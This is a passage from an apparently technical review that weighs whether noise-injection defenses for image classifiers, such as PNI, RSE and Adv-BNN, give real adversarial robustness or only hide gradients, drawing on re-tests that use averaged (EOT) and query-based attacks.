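A few-pixel attack, which searches without gradients for one to three pixels to change, has a similar problem. Jeddi and colleagues found that with three pixels changed, ResNet-20 kept 58.1% accuracy with PNI, compared with 36.4% with adversarial training. This is some of the better evidence for PNI, because hidden gradients can't explain the difference. But the search ranks candidate changes by the network's outputs, which PNI makes noisy. With one pixel changed, PNI led by only 2.2 points, and on a larger ResNet it trailed by 5.2.

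### The case against gradient obfuscation

The large drop when they switched off the noise led Rakin and colleagues to ask whether PNI's gain came from weakening the attack. They concluded that stochastic gradients were not the main cause. Their first argument was that PNI shows none of the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues.

Four of the five checks rest on experiments. PGD beat one-step FGSM, the white-box attack beat the transfer attack, a larger limit made PGD more successful, and a large enough limit brought accuracy to zero. But a weakened attack can produce all four results, as the one-pixel example showed for most of them.

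The remaining check is a random search for adversarial examples, which Rakin and colleagues did not run. They argued that it only applies when gradient-based attacks can't find adversarial examples, and that PGD does find them once the perturbation limit is raised. But the check concerns the original limit, within which Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points around an image. Such a search would need care with PNI, because a classifier that makes a random error once in 1,000 passes would make about 100 errors in 100,000 tries, even if none of the points was reliably adversarial.

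The larger problem is that the list of checks may be incomplete, as Athalye and colleagues had warned. Popovic and colleagues use PNI as a counterexample because it passes the checks but loses its advantage against an attack that averages the gradient.

Rakin and colleagues also used clean accuracy to argue that the gain was real. They expect a defense that really regularizes a network to improve robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy, and they treat a loss of clean accuracy as a possible sign of gradient obfuscation. But adversarial training, which doesn't rely on hiding gradients, would look suspicious by that standard, because it lowered ResNet-20's clean accuracy from 92.1% to 83.8%.

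Steady clean accuracy doesn't rule out obfuscation either. A little noise can leave the correct class ahead of the others, which is all that classification requires, and still flip the sign of small gradients. PGD needs the right sign at thousands of pixels. Popovic and colleagues found that clean accuracy rose with PNI on the same networks where the averaged attack eliminated PNI's advantage.

PNI sometimes lowers accuracy on clean images. ResNet-44 had the largest gain under PGD, 7.7 points, but lost 1.2 points on clean images. A variant with a separate α for every weight reached 49.1% under PGD on ResNet-20, but its clean accuracy was 80.7%, about three points below the baseline. In the paper's supplement, another PNI network has 85.0% clean accuracy against 87.5% for adversarial training, a loss that Rakin and colleagues call a sacrifice.

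The supplement also shows that PNI narrows the distribution of weights in the first convolution layer, which Rakin and colleagues take as evidence of regularization. This is weak evidence in a ResNet because the network normalizes the output of each convolution, so shrinking all of a layer's weights by the same factor barely changes the normalized output.

Rakin and colleagues attribute the gains of earlier noise defenses, including RSE, mainly to stochastic gradients, though an earlier version of their paper had said that adding noise before convolutions certainly makes a model more robust. PNI also keeps its noise on at prediction time, so the same explanation could apply to it. They ran no experiment to show that RSE's gain comes from stochastic gradients while PNI's doesn't.

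Their last argument came from running the attack for more steps. On ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD leveled off by 40 steps for both PNI and adversarial training, and PNI was still ahead at 100 steps.

But taking more steps with one noise draw each doesn't replace averaging over several draws, and the weakened attack in the one-pixel example levels off in the same way. Gao and colleagues used smaller steps to attack some defenses successfully without averaging. Smaller steps might have strengthened Rakin and colleagues' attack too, but they report varying only the number of steps.

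They did not try EOT, although Athalye and colleagues had already used it against randomized defenses. The extra computation was probably not the obstacle. Gao and colleagues measure an attack's computation by multiplying its steps by the draws per step, so seven PGD steps with 25 draws each would take 175 gradient computations per image, less than twice as many as the 100-step test.

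## How much of the gain survives when the attacker averages over the noise?

In the most direct test of Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), none of the gain survived. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet with and without PNI, and attacked them with 10 PGD steps from each of five random starting points. They attacked the PNI networks both with a single noise draw per step and with EOT, averaging 25 draws per step. The table shows their results at a perturbation limit of 4/255. The baseline, adversarial training without PNI, contains no noise, so averaging would not change its score.

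| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| PNI on weights, one α per layer (default) | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| PNI on weights, one α per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| PNI on weights, one α per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| PNI on layer outputs, one α per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| PNI on layer outputs, one α per channel | 81.92% | 55.92% | 43.34% |

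The default version went from 9.7 points above the baseline to 6.4 points below it. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 PNI networks, including five more ResNets at a limit of 2/255 and six versions of DeiT-S, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. All 16 beat their baselines under plain PGD but fell below them under PGD with EOT. The transformers fell only 1.1 to 1.7 points below, but they had noise in just one layer of each block, and the attack averaged over only five draws.

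When the attacker used single-step FGSM and averaged over the noise with EOT, seven of the 16 networks stayed ahead of their baselines, by at most 1.6 points. These gains count for little, because the same seven networks fell behind under the stronger PGD attack.

If PNI only hid gradients, averaging should have brought its accuracy back down to the baseline, but it fell below. The reason may be that PNI's noise weakens the attack during training, as suggested earlier. Consistent with this, every PNI ResNet was more accurate than its baseline on clean images, and the networks that gained most on clean images tended to lose most under EOT. At 4/255, the version with one α per weight gained 1.6 points on clean images and lost 2.9 under EOT, while the version with one α per channel gained 4.4 and lost 8.3.

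Part of the loss may therefore come from trading robust accuracy for clean accuracy. That can't explain all of it, because at 2/255 default PNI gained only 0.3 points on clean images and still lost 2.7 points under EOT.

The training recipe may also have hurt PNI. Rakin and colleagues trained with 7-step PGD on CIFAR-10, whereas Popovic and colleagues used a faster method that takes one large step per image. When noise flips the sign of a pixel's gradient, a one-step attack has no later step to correct it. PNI might lose less with the original recipe.

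### Tests in which noise kept an advantage

Jeddi and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about PNI. On CIFAR-10, they averaged over 80 noise draws at each PGD step and measured 48.65% accuracy for PNI. They don't name the network, but the number fits their ResNet-18, which under plain PGD scored 49.4% with PNI and 43.9% with adversarial training alone. If that is the network, averaging lowered PNI's accuracy by less than one point and left it almost five points above adversarial training alone.

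A likely explanation for the disagreement is that there was little noise left to average. Jeddi and colleagues had found that PNI's noise on this type of network shrank close to zero during training. A nearly noiseless network has almost the same gradient on every pass, so EOT has little to correct. Too few draws can't explain the disagreement, since Jeddi and colleagues used more than three times as many as Popovic and colleagues.

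But then the noise at prediction time can't explain the five-point lead either, so the lead would have to come from better weights or an uneven comparison. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since Jeddi and colleagues trained the baseline for 350 passes through the data with their own settings but trained PNI with Rakin and colleagues' settings. An EOT attack on the original ResNet-20 would be more informative, because that network lost 14 points when Rakin and colleagues switched off its noise.

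Jeddi and colleagues also exposed a weakness in the C&W attack that is unrelated to noisy gradients. The attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so it tends to stop just past the boundary between two classes, where fresh noise can push the prediction back to the correct class. A confidence setting, κ, makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by a margin.

The PNI network classified 66.9% of the attacked images correctly at κ = 0, 34.0% at κ = 1 and 0.8% at κ = 5. Adversarial training alone scored 0% at every setting, as expected under an attack with no fixed limit on distortion. PNI's 66.9% therefore reflects where the attack stopped more than how robust the network was.

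The evidence is more favorable for Random Self-Ensemble (RSE). Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked it with 40-step PGD on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Averaging over ten noise draws per step lowered its accuracy by "about 10%", and more draws made little further difference. They don't specify whether they mean percentage points or a proportion of the accuracy. Either way, RSE kept some robustness, even though it was trained only on clean images with noise added. Adversarial training had already done better under plain PGD, so RSE was no substitute for it.

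The best evidence that noise can help is the gain Dziedzic and Krishnan got from adding RSE's noise layers to adversarial training. They found it on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and the combination beat PNI in most cases. Their attacks on the noisy networks used EOT and ran for up to 1,000 steps.

Dziedzic and Krishnan suggest that noise works better on the values passed between layers than on the weights. Those values are about ten times as numerous as the weights and vary about ten times as much, so a network can tolerate more noise there. But where the noise is added can't be the only reason, because PNI on layer outputs did no better than PNI on weights in the ResNet-50 tests.

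Setting the noise strength by hand may matter more. When Dziedzic and Krishnan trained RSE's noise strength as PNI does, the noise usually shrank too far and the network became much less robust. This fits the earlier calculation for PNI.

### The same dispute over Adv-BNN

Adv-BNN, the follow-up to RSE that learns a distribution for each weight, was re-tested in a similar way. Liu and colleagues had relied on the noise cancelling out over many attack steps instead of averaging over it within each step. They also ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps and found that accuracy changed little after the first 20. But as the one-pixel example showed, an attack with a fixed step size can stop improving while still well below full strength.

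Zimmermann compared the plain and averaged attacks on STL-10, a set of 96×96 color images in ten classes, running each for 150 steps, after which further steps no longer helped. Averaging the gradient over the noise at each step reduced Adv-BNN's accuracy from 37.6% to 30.3% at a perturbation limit of 0.035 (about 9/255), and from 21.1% to 8.6% at 0.07. Rakin and colleagues had relied on a similar plateau when they argued that PNI's advantage at 100 steps was real.

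Zimmermann also retuned the adversarial training baseline, which raised its accuracy at 0.035 to 30.6%, up from the 27.4% that Liu and colleagues had reported. Adv-BNN originally led by 10.2 points. Averaging removed 7.3 points of that lead and the better baseline removed another 3.2, leaving Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind.

However, the retuned baseline traded clean accuracy for robustness, classifying 53.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 59.9% for Adv-BNN. At the smaller limit, Adv-BNN arguably still offered similar robustness with better clean accuracy.

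Zimmermann retrained Adv-BNN using averaged gradients to generate its training examples. Accuracy under the averaged attack rose from 30.3% to 31.2% at 0.035 and from 8.6% to 13.4% at 0.07, while clean accuracy fell to 53.2%. The better training attack made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images, which supports the idea that noise makes the training examples too easy. Zimmermann cautions that the final network's small lead over the baseline may only reflect the choice of training settings.

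The same change could be made to PNI, though averaging T draws would make its training examples about T times as expensive to generate.

### Averaging can also fail

EOT helps only with the part of the problem that randomness causes. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) showed in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* how misleading a test can be when something besides randomness also hides the gradients. They put a small image-denoising network in front of each of three adversarially trained classifiers and picked one of the three at random for every pass.

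Boytsov and colleagues tested this ensemble with AutoAttack, a widely used package of automatic attacks. They used its version for randomized defenses, which averages 20 draws per step, and added Square, an attack that uses only the model's outputs. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy.

They then generated adversarial examples against the classifiers without the denoisers. The denoisers barely change an image, so these examples also worked on the full ensemble, and its accuracy fell to 18.2%.

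Averaging had failed because the denoisers, rather than the random choice of classifier, were hiding the gradients. The randomness made this harder to notice. Square reduced the accuracy of a single classifier with a denoiser from 92.4% to 41.0%, a clear sign that the gradient attacks had missed something, but it lowered the random ensemble's accuracy by less than two points.

Boytsov and colleagues also tested random ensembles of three different architectures without denoisers. In the least robust of these, plain PGD left 64% accuracy and AutoAttack left 29%, close to the three networks' mean accuracy of 30% when attacked separately. Averaging worked well here, where the random choice of network was the main obstacle to the attack.

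RSE and PNI are closer to this second case because they add noise to otherwise ordinary networks. EOT is therefore a sensible attack on them, but 10 or 25 draws with standard settings may not find the worst image.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, show how much the other settings can matter. That defense makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, it kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues lowered this in stages:

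| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Examples made against a version that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, up to 100 draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

Adding EOT alone lowered accuracy by only about five points. The larger drops came from bypassing the rule that combined the predictions and from tuning the attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of 32×32 images in 100 classes, the strongest combination of attacks cut accuracy from 47.9% to 13.6%. Each result comes from 100 test images, so differences of a few points between stages may be due to chance.

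An earlier version of this evaluation instead used an unfairly strong attack. The code ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's limit from the previous one's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the allowed limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's inventors, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program, which would also be a good precaution in any re-test of RSE or PNI.

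They also checked the strength of an attack more directly. They retrained the last layer of the network so that every image had an adversarial example within the limit, then ran the attack and counted how many it found. The original evaluation of the defense found only 60%. For PNI, this check would be more informative than the five warning signs, because a noisy attack running at half strength would miss examples known to exist.

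### How many passes should count?

Even with a good attack, a randomized classifier's score depends on how the tester counts errors. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu examined this in *DiffBreak* for DiffPure and other defenses that clean images with a diffusion model. Most earlier tests had judged each adversarial image by a single noisy pass, a method Kassis and colleagues call statistically invalid.

That criticism is a little too strong, because single passes give a fair estimate of average accuracy over a large test set, where lucky and unlucky passes roughly cancel. But they don't show how many images an attacker could break by trying again.

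A randomized defense's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how repeated passes are scored. Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and classified each image ten times. Accuracy was 39.45% by majority vote, but 17.19% when any error in the ten passes counted as a success for the attacker.

PNI predicts from a single pass, so the stricter score applies when an attacker can resubmit an image. RSE averages many passes, so it is closer to the majority vote.

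The way attack successes were counted could also have lowered PNI's ResNet-50 results. Popovic and colleagues kept the strongest of five restarts, and if one unlucky noise draw was enough for a restart to succeed, the PNI networks had more chances to fail than the noiseless baseline. But the plain attack also used five restarts, so the counting is unlikely to explain the 16-point drop that averaging caused in the default version.

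### Attackers who can only query the model

A white-box attacker can average over the noise on their own hardware, but an attacker who sees only the model's outputs has to send another query for each draw of the noise. The model's owner can limit or charge for those queries, so noise is more useful against this second kind of attacker.

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) tested RSE and PNI on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks that use only the model's output scores. They tuned each attack against each defense, including the number of answers to average (1, 5 or 10). Six of the attacks had an L-infinity limit of 0.05, about 13/255, and the seventh had an L2 limit of 1. The table shows how often the attacks failed.

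| Defense | Clean accuracy | Failure rate of Square | Range over all seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 2% | 0–6% |
| RSE | 84.1% | 24% | 22–53% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 50% | 48–86% |
| PNI | 87.2% | 61% | 61–86% |
| Adversarial training with input noise at prediction | 87.4% | 73% | 73–92% |

PNI did better than adversarial training against five of the seven attacks. But adding plain Gaussian noise to the input of the adversarially trained network, without retraining it, did better than PNI against all seven. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the adversarially trained network was a strong one from earlier work, but it suggests that a defender can benefit from noise without learning its strength.

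Many of these attacks estimate slopes as ZOO does, from the outputs at two points a small distance μ apart. If the defender adds noise of size ν to each query, the error in the estimated slope grows with ν/μ. The attacker can reduce this error by moving the points further apart, but the estimate then matches the slope at the image less closely. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of one such attack, NES, from 5.1% to 22.8%.

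Averaging helps these attackers too, but it takes extra queries. On a CIFAR-10 network with input noise, averaging ten answers instead of using one cut NES's failure rate from 48% to 34%, but raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 1,448 to 5,763. With a fixed budget of 10,000 queries on ImageNet, averaging made NES slightly worse but cut Square's failure rate from 35% to 17%.

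Qin and colleagues point out that defenses which combine many noisy passes, such as randomized smoothing, remove some of the noise that the attacker would otherwise have to average out. The same should apply to RSE, since each query to a 50-pass ensemble returns an output with most of the noise averaged out.

Attacks that use only the predicted label are less successful. Dziedzic and Krishnan tried one that starts from a misclassified image and moves it gradually towards the original. Against RSE, only about 20% of the starting images were still misclassified on a later pass, and the attack failed. They note that repeating each query would partly fix this, but an attack that already takes a lot of computation would then take several times more.

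An attacker can avoid most of this extra work by training a similar model and making adversarial examples against that model instead. Qin and colleagues didn't test these transfer attacks because such attacks usually require the target's training data, which is hard to obtain. If the attacker has the data, noise may not help much, since PNI and ordinary adversarial training scored almost the same in the transfer test by Rakin and colleagues.
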